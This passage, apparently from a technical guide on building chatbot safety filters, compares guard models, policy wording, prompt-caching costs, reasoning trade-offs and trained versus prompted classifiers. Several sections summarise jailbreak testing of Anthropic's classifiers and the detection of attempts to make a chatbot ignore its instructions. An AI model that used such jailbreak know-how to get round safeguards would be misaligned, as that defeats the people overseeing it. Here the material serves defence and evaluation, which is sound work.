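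SafePyramid is harder than most filtering of incoming messages. Its rules concern what the chatbot says in conversations of about 13 turns, and a filter that only has to answer "safe" or "unsafe" can be right even if it misses a violated rule. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the strongest models when the benchmark came out in June 2026, and newer ones probably score higher. The guard models are closer to what an operator would run on every message, and their results are a good reason to keep a small filter's policy short and free of nested exceptions.

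### A middle label for borderline messages

Some guard models have a third label for messages on which reasonable policies differ. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one called "controversial". To find such messages, the Qwen team trained stricter and looser versions of the model by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe training examples. They applied the label wherever the two versions classified a message differently. An operator can then treat controversial messages as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting).

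The choice can change the results dramatically. The researchers behind *YuFeng-XGuard* tested the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, in both settings. Its F1 scores on users' prompts, in percent, included these:

| Test set | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 76.5 | 58.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 77.5 | 65.8 |
| Aegis | 82.1 | 87.9 |
| PolyGuard (multilingual) | 80.3 | 83.1 |
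| RTP-LX (multilingual) | 41.7 | 75.5 |

On the two multilingual sets, the average rises from 61.0 in the loose setting to 79.3 in the strict one, almost entirely because of RTP-LX. The strict setting does much worse on ToxicChat's real conversations. Across ten general test sets, including the first three in the table, the two settings have nearly equal averages of 76.2 and 75.6. The model is the same throughout, so the differences mostly reflect how strict each dataset's labels are.

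The Qwen team's own tests on seven sets of English prompts gave the 0.6-billion-parameter model a headline average F1 of 88.1, but that average uses whichever setting scored better on each set. Using either setting throughout gives an average of about 85. The lower figure is more realistic because an operator has to choose a setting before seeing the answers.

A two-label version of the 4-billion-parameter model gives some idea of what the middle label adds. It scored 71.1 on ToxicChat, between the strict setting's 66.2 and the loose setting's 80.9. On Aegis it scored 86.1, between the loose setting's 75.3 and the strict setting's 90.9. With only two labels, the model's boundary between categories was a compromise that suited neither dataset especially well.

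An operator can also let a prompted filter give a third answer, such as "unclear", and send those messages to a reviewer or a slower model. That would suit the question about sleeping pills. But Qwen3Guard learned its middle label from more than a million training samples, and a model given only a definition of "unclear" may use it too often or too rarely. The operator needs to test how many messages the filter labels "unclear".

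### How wording changes results by category

Rewording a policy can make a model better at recognizing one category and worse at recognizing another. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Spotify on 2,115 playlist requests typed by users of a music platform. GPT-4o-mini assigned each request to one category, such as hate, self-harm, sexual content or "not violating". The researchers rewrote the category descriptions in several styles and tried to keep the meaning the same. Accuracy was highest with bullet points and sections, and lowest with long-winded descriptions.

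Two of the styles, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, had almost identical overall accuracy, at 78.90% and 78.97%. Their accuracy on individual categories still differed, because they led the model to answer some requests differently. An operator who compared only the overall scores would see almost no difference, even if the edit had made the filter worse at recognising self-harm.

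Changing the policy's format from plain text to a structured format (XML, YAML or JSON) also affected accuracy. When Palla and colleagues gradually added facts and examples to the descriptions, accuracy improved on average, but much more in some categories than in others. The long-winded descriptions that did poorly, by contrast, used more words to convey the same information. The researchers added facts and examples together, so the experiment can't show how much the examples contributed.

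GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to punctuation. Either way, an easy precaution is to recompute the confusion table, as well as the overall score, after every edit to the prompt.

### Ways to reduce the confusion

A precedence rule states which category applies when content fits two. Llama Guard's policy has one for criminal planning, which covers only content that fits none of the other categories. Such a rule takes one sentence and would settle how to classify the note to the family at the mosque, but a model may not follow it reliably. In one test by the YuFeng-XGuard researchers, models received new rules for an online shop, and their precision (the share of flagged content that broke the rules) was at least 92%. In another, the instructions widened or narrowed a category the models already had, and precision was only 50% to 65%. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b,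 it was 99% in the first test and 52% in the second. The tests used different content, but changing the boundaries of a familiar category seems to be harder for a model than adding a new one.

Paired examples show the model where that boundary lies. An operator could label the note to the family at the mosque "hate" and add a second example, "Write a note telling my landlord to leave town or else", labeled "violence". The two requests differ only in their target, so they illustrate the rule better than two unrelated threats would. The Qwen team used pairs in training for a similar purpose, matching "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the model would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. Their report doesn't measure how much the pairs helped, and the cake question is far from the boundary. The best evidence for examples is Llama Guard's improvement by category, which came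 from a mix of examples rather than from pairs alone. Ten categories form 45 possible pairs, too many to illustrate, so the operator should use the confusion table to find the few that matter.

Merging two categories removes the boundary between them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reduced the 12 hazards of AILuminate, a public safety standard, to seven categories. It combined violence with weapons, and hate with defamation, because the same features of a text indicate both. It also merged hazards that had too few training examples to stand alone. Even so, Llama Guard 3, the best of the guard models considered as a source of training labels, had an average F1 of only 0.517 across categories on the paper's benchmark.

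Merging also discards information the operator may need. One category in Cruz Filho and colleagues' scheme contains both ordinary sexual content and child sexual abuse material. These call for very different responses, so the researchers flag child sexual abuse material at maximum severity. In the invented confusion table above, merging self-harm with violence would eliminate all 28 mix-ups, but the software could no longer identify which users need the helpline. Merging makes sense only for categories that lead to the same response.

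The last option is to ask a separate question for each category. The SafePyramid results suggest that this can help small models, and *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with long combined policies. When one prompt contained all the safety instructions, the scores from ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, became too degraded to be meaningful, though the paper gives no figures. Separate questions require an extra call for each category, and the software has to combine the answers.

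*GLiGuard* (2026) presents a small guard model (0.3 billion parameters) that gives a safe-or-unsafe verdict and separately names any harm categories. The paper tested flagging every message with a harm category, even if the verdict was "safe". This raised F1 from 93.4% to 97.7% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of clearly harmful prompts. On OpenAI's moderation texts, which include more borderline cases, F1 fell from 73.0% to 69.0% because of extra false alarms. A single yes among many category questions is therefore a poor reason to block a message. An operator could first ask whether the message is dangerous and use the category questions only to choose the response. This avoids the extra false alarms, but it can't recover dangerous messages that the first question missed.

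### When people disagree about the label

A test counts a filter's answer as wrong whenever it differs from the label, even if many people would dispute the label. Machlovi and colleagues combined ten human-labelled datasets into one benchmark with only two labels, safe and unsafe. One tweet in it, labelled "unsafe", reads "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child". Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation model both classified it as safe, and both answers counted as wrong. The tweet comes from a dataset that distinguishes hate from offensive language, a distinction that Machlovi and colleagues describe as ambiguous.

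Labels also conflict between datasets because their creators followed different policies. When the YuFeng-XGuard researchers relabelled public training data under a single policy, some samples changed from safe to unsafe or vice versa. They removed some of these samples, about 10% of the data.

People, like language models, find it harder to choose a category than to give a verdict. *HINTBench* (2026) asked human reviewers to find the risky steps in records of AI agents' actions. They did this with an F1 of 89.6%, which fell to 73.2% when they also had to name the type of risk. Chat messages are shorter and may be easier to sort, but a filter that names the right category 75% of the time may still be closer to human performance than it seems. SafePyramid has no human baseline, so nobody knows how far GPT-5.5's 12.9% is from what a careful person would achieve.

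Wrong labels limit the accuracy a filter can score on a test. If 10% of a test's safe-or-unsafe labels are wrong at random, a perfect filter scores 90%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. An operator can estimate this limit by having two people independently label the same few hundred messages and comparing their answers for each pair of categories. If they often disagree about whether a message belongs under hate or violence, the policy's definitions need to be clearer before anyone adjusts the filter.

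## What examples, categories and reasoning cost

Asking about each category separately, including examples and having the model write out its reasoning all increase the number of tokens needed to classify each message. Providers charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads.

### The price of one verdict

The cost *C* of one verdict is

$$C = p_{\text{in}}\,(I + D + E + M) + p_{\text{out}}\,O$$

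Here *I*, *D*, *E* and *M* are the numbers of tokens in the instructions, definitions, examples and message, *O* is the number of output tokens, and the two *p*s are the prices per token.

A filter with six categories might use 80 tokens of instructions and a 70-token definition of each category to check a 60-token message. One zero-shot call covering all six categories then has 80 + 6 × 70 + 60 = 560 input tokens. Three 50-token examples per category add 900, for a total of 1,460. If each call covers only one category, a zero-shot call has 210 input tokens and the six calls together have 1,260, because every call repeats the instructions and the message. With the examples, the six calls have 2,160.

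Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a page in its developer documentation, lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If each answer takes five output tokens, screening a million messages costs:

| Prompt | Input tokens per message | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, one call | 560 | $58.50 |
| Few-shot, one call | 1,460 | $148.50 |
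| Zero-shot, six calls | 1,260 | $141.00 |
| Few-shot, six calls | 2,160 | $231.00 |

The examples make a single call about two and a half times as expensive, but the difference is only $90 per million messages. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much per token, so the same examples would add $3,600 per million messages with that model. The relative increase is smaller for longer messages. In the sample of Anthropic's chatbot traffic described earlier, the average input was about 19,300 tokens, and 900 tokens of examples would increase the input cost of screening it by less than 5%.

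### Reusing the start of the prompt

A language model's computation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 1,400 tokens, the provider can therefore store the results for those tokens and reuse them, which is called prefix caching. Prefix caching works well for a filter because the instructions, definitions and examples stay the same and only the message at the end of the prompt changes.

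Anthropic and OpenAI charge similar prices for prompt caching. Storing a prefix costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reusing it costs a tenth of the ordinary price on Haiku 5.5 and most recent OpenAI models. By default, Anthropic keeps the stored prefix for five minutes and OpenAI keeps it for at least 30, and each use restarts that period.

A prefix also has to reach a minimum length, which is 512 tokens for Haiku 5.5 and 1,024 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later models. The zero-shot prefix in the example has 500 tokens, so it is too short for either. The few-shot prefix has 1,400 and qualifies for both. On Haiku 5.5, leaving out the occasional cost of storing the prefix, a million messages would cost:

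| Prompt | Prefix tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 500 | $58.50 | not available |
| Zero-shot with 12 more tokens | 512 | $59.70 | $13.62 |
| Few-shot | 1,400 | $148.50 | $22.50 |

Including the cost of storing the prefix, the few-shot prompt becomes cheaper than the original zero-shot one from the fifth message, as long as each message arrives before the stored prefix expires. The cheapest option is to add 12 tokens to the zero-shot prompt. Anthropic recommends such an expansion when a prompt falls just short of the minimum length.

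OpenAI gives a formula for when this pays. Let *L* be the length of the short prefix, *M* the minimum length, *w* and *r* the prices of storing and reusing a token relative to the ordinary price, and *N* the number of requests. Keeping the short prefix costs *NL*. Expanding it to the minimum costs *M*(*w* + (*N* − 1)*r*), for one write and *N* − 1 reads. The two are equal when

$$L = M\left(r + \frac{w - r}{N}\right)$$

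With *M* = 1,024, *r* = 0.1 and *w* = 1.25, the break-even length is about 495 tokens for three requests, so expanding the 500-token prefix saves money by the third message. As the number of requests grows, the break-even length falls towards 102 tokens.

The extra 524 tokens would hold ten examples of 50 tokens each, so the operator of a busy filter can add them and pay less than before. The examples may make the verdicts worse, so they still need testing despite the saving. OpenAI recommends expanding the prompt only with useful material and checking that results remain stable.

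Caching can also make separate category questions cheaper. Their prefixes have only 150 tokens without examples and 300 with three, too few for either provider to cache. On Haiku 5.5, the operator could expand each prefix to 512 tokens, which leaves room for seven examples per category. The six calls would then cost about $82 per million messages, compared with $141 for six uncached calls without examples.

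### When the cache misses

These savings depend on the provider finding the stored prefix. When it doesn't, a call with the few-shot prompt costs more than an ordinary call, because the operator pays to store the prefix again. At Haiku 5.5's prices, the few-shot prompt is cheaper than the 500-token zero-shot one only if the provider finds the prefix on at least 78% of calls.

A filter that receives one message every ten minutes would miss the cache every time with Anthropic's default setting, so its operator would pay $183.50 per million messages, compared with $148.50 without caching. Anthropic offers storage for an hour at twice the ordinary input price, and OpenAI offers 12 hours at two and a half times. Busy filters can also miss the cache. On Anthropic's service, a stored prefix becomes available only once the first response has begun, so messages that arrive together before then all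 miss. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, warns that its automatic caching does not guarantee a match even for identical prompts.

The software also has to mark the end of the reusable part correctly. Anthropic's automatic setting puts the mark at the end of the prompt, after the user's message. Since that message changes each time, the stored text never matches the next prompt, and the operator pays the higher storage price every time without reusing anything. For the few-shot filter, this mistake would cost $185 per million messages. Placing the mark just after the last example avoids it.

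OpenAI describes a model that judges whether a user was satisfied with a conversation, a deployment much like a few-shot filter. Its fixed instructions and labelled examples are just long enough to be cached, and about 70% of its input tokens come from the cache. In the six-category filter, a 70% share would mean that many calls had missed the cache, because the prefix makes up 96% of the few-shot prompt. In OpenAI's example, the share may be lower because the conversations are long.

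Caching reduces a filter's cost more than its delay. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that, in tests, caching made the first token arrive 67% sooner for prompts of 150,000 tokens or more, but only 7% sooner for prompts of 1,024 tokens.

### Why retrieved examples weaken caching

The provider can reuse its processing of an earlier prompt only up to the first token that differs. Retrieved examples vary from message to message, so if they come before the policy, the provider can't reuse its processing of the policy or anything else that follows them. Putting the same examples in a different order also prevents reuse from the point where the order changes.

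It is better to put the policy first, then the retrieved examples, then the message. If the policy has 512 tokens and the software retrieves five examples of 50 tokens, a million messages cost $38.62 on Haiku 5.5, compared with $22.50 for the 18 fixed examples. That $38.62 doesn't include the cost of converting each message into an embedding and searching the library.

An operator could recover some of the saving by preparing a fixed set of examples for each of a few topics and choosing one set per message. Each set would need enough traffic to stay in the cache, and the examples would match the messages less closely. None of the retrieval experiments described earlier tested this compromise.

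### How long the policy should be

Caching can make a long policy cheap, but the model still has to apply it correctly. In its guide to gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI says that policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best in early testing, and that policies of around 10,000 tokens still produce reasonable output. A shorter policy may leave out necessary detail, and a longer one may confuse the model.

For a policy with several categories, the guide recommends compressing each category's rules to between 300 and 600 tokens, including one or two examples each of violations and safe content. Six categories would take 1,800 to 3,600 tokens, far more than the recommended 400 to 600, so that range makes most sense as advice for a single policy. The guide also warns that each extra policy in a prompt reduces accuracy slightly but meaningfully, and suggests testing which ones to include.

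The guide gives no measurements for any of this, and it covers only one family of models, from October 2025. OpenAI says that no single length suits everyone. Judging by the SafePyramid results, a 2,000-token policy of plain, independent rules could well be easier to apply than an 800-token policy full of exceptions.

### The time reasoning takes

A model can read many input tokens at once but writes its output one token at a time. If Haiku 5.5 wrote 290 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the reasoning would cost $145 per million messages. The filter with the cached few-shot prompt costs a total of $22.50 for the same number of messages, so adding reasoning would make it more than seven times as expensive.

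The delay is a bigger problem for a user waiting for an answer. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, timed several guard models on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a label, and Llama Guard 3 gives the label directly. The F1 scores are averages over ten tests, half on users' prompts and half on chatbots' responses:

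| Model | Time per query | Output tokens per query | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 3 billion parameters | 3.80 s | 282 | 83.2 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 4.41 s | 289 | 83.8 |
| CoLaGuard, 3 billion | 0.32 s | 13 | 83.4 |
| CoLaGuard, 8 billion | 0.34 s | 13 | 83.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.11 s | 3.7 | 75.6 |

GuardReasoner takes about 40 times as long as a Llama Guard 3 model of the same size. Users would notice the delay of more than four seconds before the chatbot starts to reply.

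Sai and colleagues' model, CoLaGuard, avoids most of this delay through latent reasoning. It feeds its internal state back into itself six times before giving the label, instead of writing out its reasoning. The researchers first trained it on written reasoning and then replaced the written steps one by one. The six rounds seem to help, since skipping them lowers the F1 from 83.8% to 80.9%. But nobody can read this reasoning to check a label, and an operator can't add it to an ordinary model by changing the prompt.

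Timings depend heavily on the set-up. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, processed eight inputs together and measured 0.79 seconds per input for the larger GuardReasoner and 0.03 for Llama Guard 3, so reasoning was still about 27 times slower. These figures are probably the time for a batch divided by eight. If so, they measure how much traffic the hardware can handle, and each user waits longer than the reported time.

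### How much reasoning improves the verdict

The eight-point difference in F1 between Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner is not all due to reasoning, because the two models also learned from different data. For a fairer comparison, Liu and colleagues started with GuardReasoner and trained one version to give only labels and another to keep writing its reasoning. With 8 billion parameters, the label-only version had an F1 of 81.6% on users' requests, against 80.5% for the reasoning version. On chatbots' responses, the reasoning version was ahead by 80.8% to 79.9%.

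Differences of about a point mean little when they come from single training runs. The label-only version may also have kept some benefit from GuardReasoner's earlier training on written reasoning. For incoming messages, though, the comparison provides no evidence that a trained guard model needs to write out its reasoning each time.

General models that follow a prompt may gain more from reasoning. Sai and colleagues list results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of users' prompts. Its average F1 was 74.2% when it answered directly and 80.6% when it reasoned first. The comparison doesn't show whether reasoning improved the model's ranking of prompts or just made it more or less strict.

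Some guard models give the label first and explain it only on request. In Liu and colleagues' tests, YuFeng-XGuard took 0.03 seconds per input for the label and another 1.16 seconds for the explanation. An operator can request explanations only for blocked messages, to help a person review them, so most users never wait for one.

### Reasoning under a strict limit on false alarms

Reasoning has a serious weakness when an operator allows very few false alarms, and F1 and accuracy can hide it. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested this at Apple in *Reasoning's Razor*. The two tasks were to decide whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response was unsafe, and to detect answers that the accompanying source text did not support.

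The researchers tested ordinary language models used zero-shot, models built to reason, and models fine-tuned for one of the two tasks. Each model classified the same texts with and without reasoning. To switch off reasoning in models that reason by default, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section. In both modes, they computed the score from the probabilities of the two labels, as described earlier for Llama Guard.

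They then measured accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 and recall with the threshold raised until the false positive rate was at most 1%, 3% or 5%. The table gives results for six of the models on the safety task, averaged over nine test sets. Each cell has the result without reasoning, then with it, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall at 1% | Recall at 3% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
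| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 | 54.8 → 32.2 | 62.6 → 46.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 80.0 → 77.7 | 31.8 → 29.5 | 49.3 → 44.2 | 57.4 → 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 24.1 | 54.4 → 44.9 | 62.5 → 57.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 80.4 → 80.6 | 31.7 → 8.1 | 52.2 → 27.3 | 59.1 → 40.2 |
| K2-Think | 81.7 → 82.4 | 39.8 → 16.1 | 55.4 → 37.7 | 62.9 → 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 81.9 → 80.2 | 39.9 → 22.3 | 55.5 → 43.4 | 63.4 → 54.9 |

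Reasoning lowered recall for all six models at all three limits. On this task, it raised accuracy by at most 3.7 points for four of the models and lowered it for the other two. Chegini and colleagues conclude that reasoning raises overall accuracy, but the gains were larger when models checked answers against a source text than they were here.

ToxicChat's real conversations are the best guide to how this affects an incoming filter. On these prompts, reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 86.7% to 92.6% but lowered its recall at a 1% false positive rate from 63.0% to 27.3%. In the earlier example of a million messages, 5,000 of them dangerous, both versions would wrongly flag 9,950 safe messages at that rate. The version without reasoning would catch 3,150 dangerous messages, and the version with reasoning would catch 1,365. At the usual threshold, the reasoning version would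 catch 4,420 but wrongly flag almost 67,000 safe messages.

The researchers attribute the loss to the extreme scores that reasoning produces. Without reasoning, many of the fine-tuned model's false alarms had middling scores, so a higher threshold could remove them and keep the clearest dangerous messages. With reasoning, a threshold high enough to remove the false alarms also removed many dangerous messages.

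To see how this happens, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and recorded the probability the model gave that the message was unsafe. For one safe ToxicChat message, this score rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned its way to the wrong answer. The average score over all false alarms also rose steadily. Part of that rise is expected, because a safe message counts as a false alarm only if its final score is above 50%, but this doesn't explain why the scores ended so close to 100%.

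They tried three ways around the problem:

- **Stated confidence.** When QwQ gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, its recall at the 1% limit averaged 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. Scores from the label probabilities, using the same prompts, gave 16.8% and 30.6%. Models tend to state only a few different numbers, which makes it hard to set a precise threshold.
- **A certainty rule in the prompt.** Telling QwQ to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%. K2-Think improved from 35.9% to 55.0%. Both models still did better overall without reasoning.
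- **Averaging the two scores.** Chegini and colleagues present this as a way to keep the strengths of both modes, and it worked well for checking answers against sources. On the safety task it was less impressive. For Qwen2.5 32B, the average score gave a recall of 33.0% at the 1% limit, below the 36.1% without reasoning, and the operator would have to run the model both ways.

Reasoning helped at the 1% limit in some cases. On questions about COVID-19, it raised QwQ's recall of unsupported answers from 26.6% to 70.6%. At the usual threshold, QwQ wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers to these questions, so there were few confident mistakes to exclude.

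The exact losses are uncertain for some test sets. The Aegis set has only 359 prompts, so a 1% limit allows at most three false alarms, and a few wrong labels could use up all three. The measured loss would be largest for a model that is confidently right about the mislabelled messages. But the pattern holds on larger sets such as ToxicChat, and the newer DeepSeek model in the Iris Content Guard tests also lost much of its recall under a tighter limit.

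The zero-shot safety prompts in this study contained only an instruction to decide whether the text was safe, with no written policy. The better results of reasoning models on custom policies suggest that reasoning helps more when a filter must apply unusual rules or exceptions. An operator with such a policy should compare the filter with and without reasoning at the highest false positive rate they can accept, using enough safe messages to measure that rate. With 10,000 safe messages, a 1% limit allows 100 false alarms, so a few wrong labels would no longer decide the result.

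## Prompted filters compared with small trained classifiers

An operator who has labelled thousands of messages to test a filter could use some of them to train a classifier instead of prompting a language model. A few-shot prompt has room for only a few dozen examples, while training can use thousands. Training can also make a small model good enough, which saves time and money on every message. But the operator usually has to retrain the model when the policy changes.

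OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to apply written policies, but acknowledged at its release that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform it. A prompted model without that training would probably trail such classifiers by even more.

### Anthropic's test against jailbreaks

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues compared trained and prompted classifiers as safeguards for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each system had to stop requests for help with chemical weapons and checked both the user's input and the chatbot's output. The trained system used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The prompted systems used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three ways: zero-shot, with written reasoning, and with 32 examples from the training data.

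The researchers tested each system against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a chatbot's safeguards, using techniques absent from the training data. Without a filter, 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than 5% with the trained classifiers. All three prompted systems let through more attacks than the classifiers did, but the paper shows their scores only in a chart.

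To keep false alarms down, the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- at most 5% of single harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, could trigger the filter;
- refusals in longer WildChat conversations could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points;
- refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, could rise by at most 5 points.

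The trained system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, or about 19 additional refusals. All the prompted systems raised the rate more.

The trained system was also the cheapest, adding 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. At the prices of the time, zero-shot Sonnet classifiers would have added about 90%. The difference comes from model size, since a prompted Haiku would have cost about as much as a trained one. Sharma and colleagues did not test a prompted Haiku, so their results don't show how much training improved the same model.

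The trained input classifier and the zero-shot one read the same instructions, so the wording can't explain the gap between them. Those instructions described the danger in a few general sentences, but language models wrote the training examples from a much more detailed policy, which listed forbidden activities and dozens of harmless topics, such as the chemistry of fireworks. Some of the trained system's advantage may therefore come from that policy, which an operator could also put in a prompt.

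Another experiment in the paper suggests why prompting might still fall short. Classifiers trained from the raw version of Haiku did better than ones trained from the version already trained to be a safe chatbot. Sharma and colleagues suspect that what the chatbot version had already learned about harm interfered. For example, it might treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, while this policy covered only chemical weapons. A prompted filter would have the same problem, because it normally runs on a model with that safety training.

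Trained classifiers can still have a high false positive rate for some groups of users. The finished system's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set but 26% of those in a harder, graduate-level set. An earlier prototype refused about 44% of all traffic because its developers prioritized robustness.

### Thousands of labels for each community

An older study measured what a large set of human decisions can add. Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *SLM-Mod*, collected 10,000 comments from each of 15 Reddit communities, half of which moderators had removed. They trained a separate copy of three small models on 8,000 comments from each community and tested it on the other 2,000. Three large models judged the same test comments zero-shot. Every model also received the community's rules and the preceding comment. The average results, in percent, were:

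| Model | Use | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo | Trained | 77.9 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Trained | 77.2 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained | 72.5 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 65.8 | 76.3 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Zero-shot | 65.8 | 77.0 | 43.3 |
| Command R+ | Zero-shot | 60.5 | 85.5 | 22.8 |

Zhan and colleagues report that the small models were 11.5% more accurate on average, with higher recall but lower precision. The lower precision is clear only in comparison with Command R+, which missed more than three quarters of the removed comments. Mistral NeMo's precision was slightly higher than GPT-4o's.

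The large gap in recall is partly because Mistral NeMo was stricter. The averages imply that it wrongly flagged about 22% of the comments that moderators had kept, compared with about 14% for GPT-4o. A lower threshold would have raised GPT-4o's recall, but the study used its written verdicts. The study also reports AUROC for two communities, about 0.79 for Mistral NeMo and 0.69 for GPT-4o. These values nearly match the models' average accuracies there, as one would expect if the researchers calculated AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts. If so, the AUROC gives little information about how well GPT-4o could have ranked the comments.

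Training clearly improved accuracy when the model stayed the same. Training on the 8,000 comments raised Mistral NeMo's average accuracy by about 17 points, from 61%. Before this training, the Llama and Gemma models scored close to random guessing, but they were base models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

Adding a few examples to the prompt did not produce a gain nearly this large. In the five communities where the large models had done best, four random examples raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 75.0% to 75.4%. They lowered GPT-4o mini's by about three points and raised Command R+'s by about four. The trained Mistral NeMo averaged 83.9% in the same communities.

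All these models are old, and newer ones may apply the rules better, but past decisions can still show how moderators interpret a short rule. One debate community banned misuse of "delta", the token that users award for a persuasive argument. The training data included removed comments containing little more than that word, and the trained models flagged nearly identical comments in the test. These counted as errors because moderators had left the comments up, but Zhan and colleagues judged that the models were right and that the moderators had perhaps missed the comments.

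### A classifier on a model's internal activations

Training a classifier doesn't always require thousands of examples or any change to the language model. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) used a small model only to turn each message into numbers, then trained a much simpler classifier on those numbers.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, that represents what it has worked out so far. The researchers ran messages through Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and took the activations after one of its 24 layers. For each message, this gave a list *h* of 896 numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and chooses "safe" or "unsafe" by the sign of the total. Fitting it means choosing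 the weights *w* and the constant to minimise

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where *y* is 1 for an unsafe example and −1 for a safe one. With 15 examples and 897 adjustable numbers, countless choices would fit the examples perfectly. The second term favours small weights, which makes the classifier less likely to seize on a quirk of one message. The researchers set *α*, the strength of this preference, to 10.

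Using activations from layer 12, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.87 after 15 examples and 0.95 with more, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o. The software can skip the layers after the twelfth, so this takes less computation than running the full model. An operator whose chatbot runs on an open model could reuse the activations it produces while processing the message, adding almost no computation.

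However, the test was unusually easy for a trained classifier. All the unsafe messages came from a dataset of harmful questions, and all the safe ones came from a log of real chatbot conversations. Unlike GPT-4o, the classifier could score well by learning to tell the two sources apart, for example by their typical length or phrasing.

A second task in the paper, detecting attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions, avoids the problem because its examples all came from one dataset. The classifier needed 55 examples to match GPT-4o's F1 of 0.92 and eventually reached 0.98. This is better evidence that the method works, but it also suggests that a real filter would probably need more than 15 examples.

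### What a win over a zero-shot model leaves open

Both 2024 studies compare a small model trained on the same kind of labels used in the test with a large model that in most cases saw none. A win for the small model shows that the labels contain useful information, but not that training is the best way to use them. The large model might have done even better with the same labels, either through fine-tuning or with the most relevant labeled examples retrieved for each message. The comparison also doesn't show that small models are better suited to moderation, although *SLM-Mod*'s subtitle could suggest it.

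A fairer experiment would compare training and prompting on the same model, with the same labels and at the same false positive rate. None of these studies does this. Anthropic's comes closest of the three, because its few-shot prompt drew on the training data and its thresholds were chosen to keep false positives under a limit.

In the more recent Iris Content Guard tests, described earlier, the prompted model had a written policy. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed 10% false alarms, their trained classifier caught only slightly more harmful requests than a prompted DeepSeek model, but it caught far more when they allowed 5%. Training a classifier therefore makes the most sense for operators who can tolerate few false alarms.

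### Small guard models in 2026

An operator without a labelled dataset can still use a small classifier that somebody else has trained. How well it suits the operator depends on whether it can apply a different policy:

| Model | Parameters | What the operator can change without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | Add categories, or widen and narrow existing ones |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | Thresholds; new policies need testing first |
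| HaloGuard | 0.8 and 4 billion | Thresholds and the response to each category |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | Which of the trained tasks and labels to use |

*YuFeng-XGuard* describes the most flexible of these models. The model uses 28 risk categories by default, but its developers also trained the 8-billion-parameter version to follow new rules in the prompt. They had another model invent rules for existing training examples, so that the correct label depended on the rules as well as the message. The 0.6-billion-parameter version was distilled from the larger one, meaning it was trained to imitate it. The paper says the smaller version has the larger one's classification and reasoning abilities, but mentions training on new rules only for the 8-billion version. As described earlier, even that version was much less precise when the instructions changed the boundary of a familiar category.

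HaloGuard has a fixed policy, which its developers divided into 2,940 subcategories. They had language models generate about 1.26 million training records in 46 languages (*HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026). Many harmful prompts have a harmless twin that keeps the topic and vocabulary but changes the purpose. For instance, a request for help with arson might have a twin about how investigators detect it. These twins work like hard negatives in a few-shot prompt, but there are too many to fit in one.

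The 0.8-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 90.9% across seven sets of prompts and the larger one 92.1%, compared with 87.0% for the best of the other guard models. The smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of dangerous ones. For the larger model, the paper gives a false positive rate of 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another. If the second figure is right, the larger model had higher recall than the smaller one but not a lower false positive rate.

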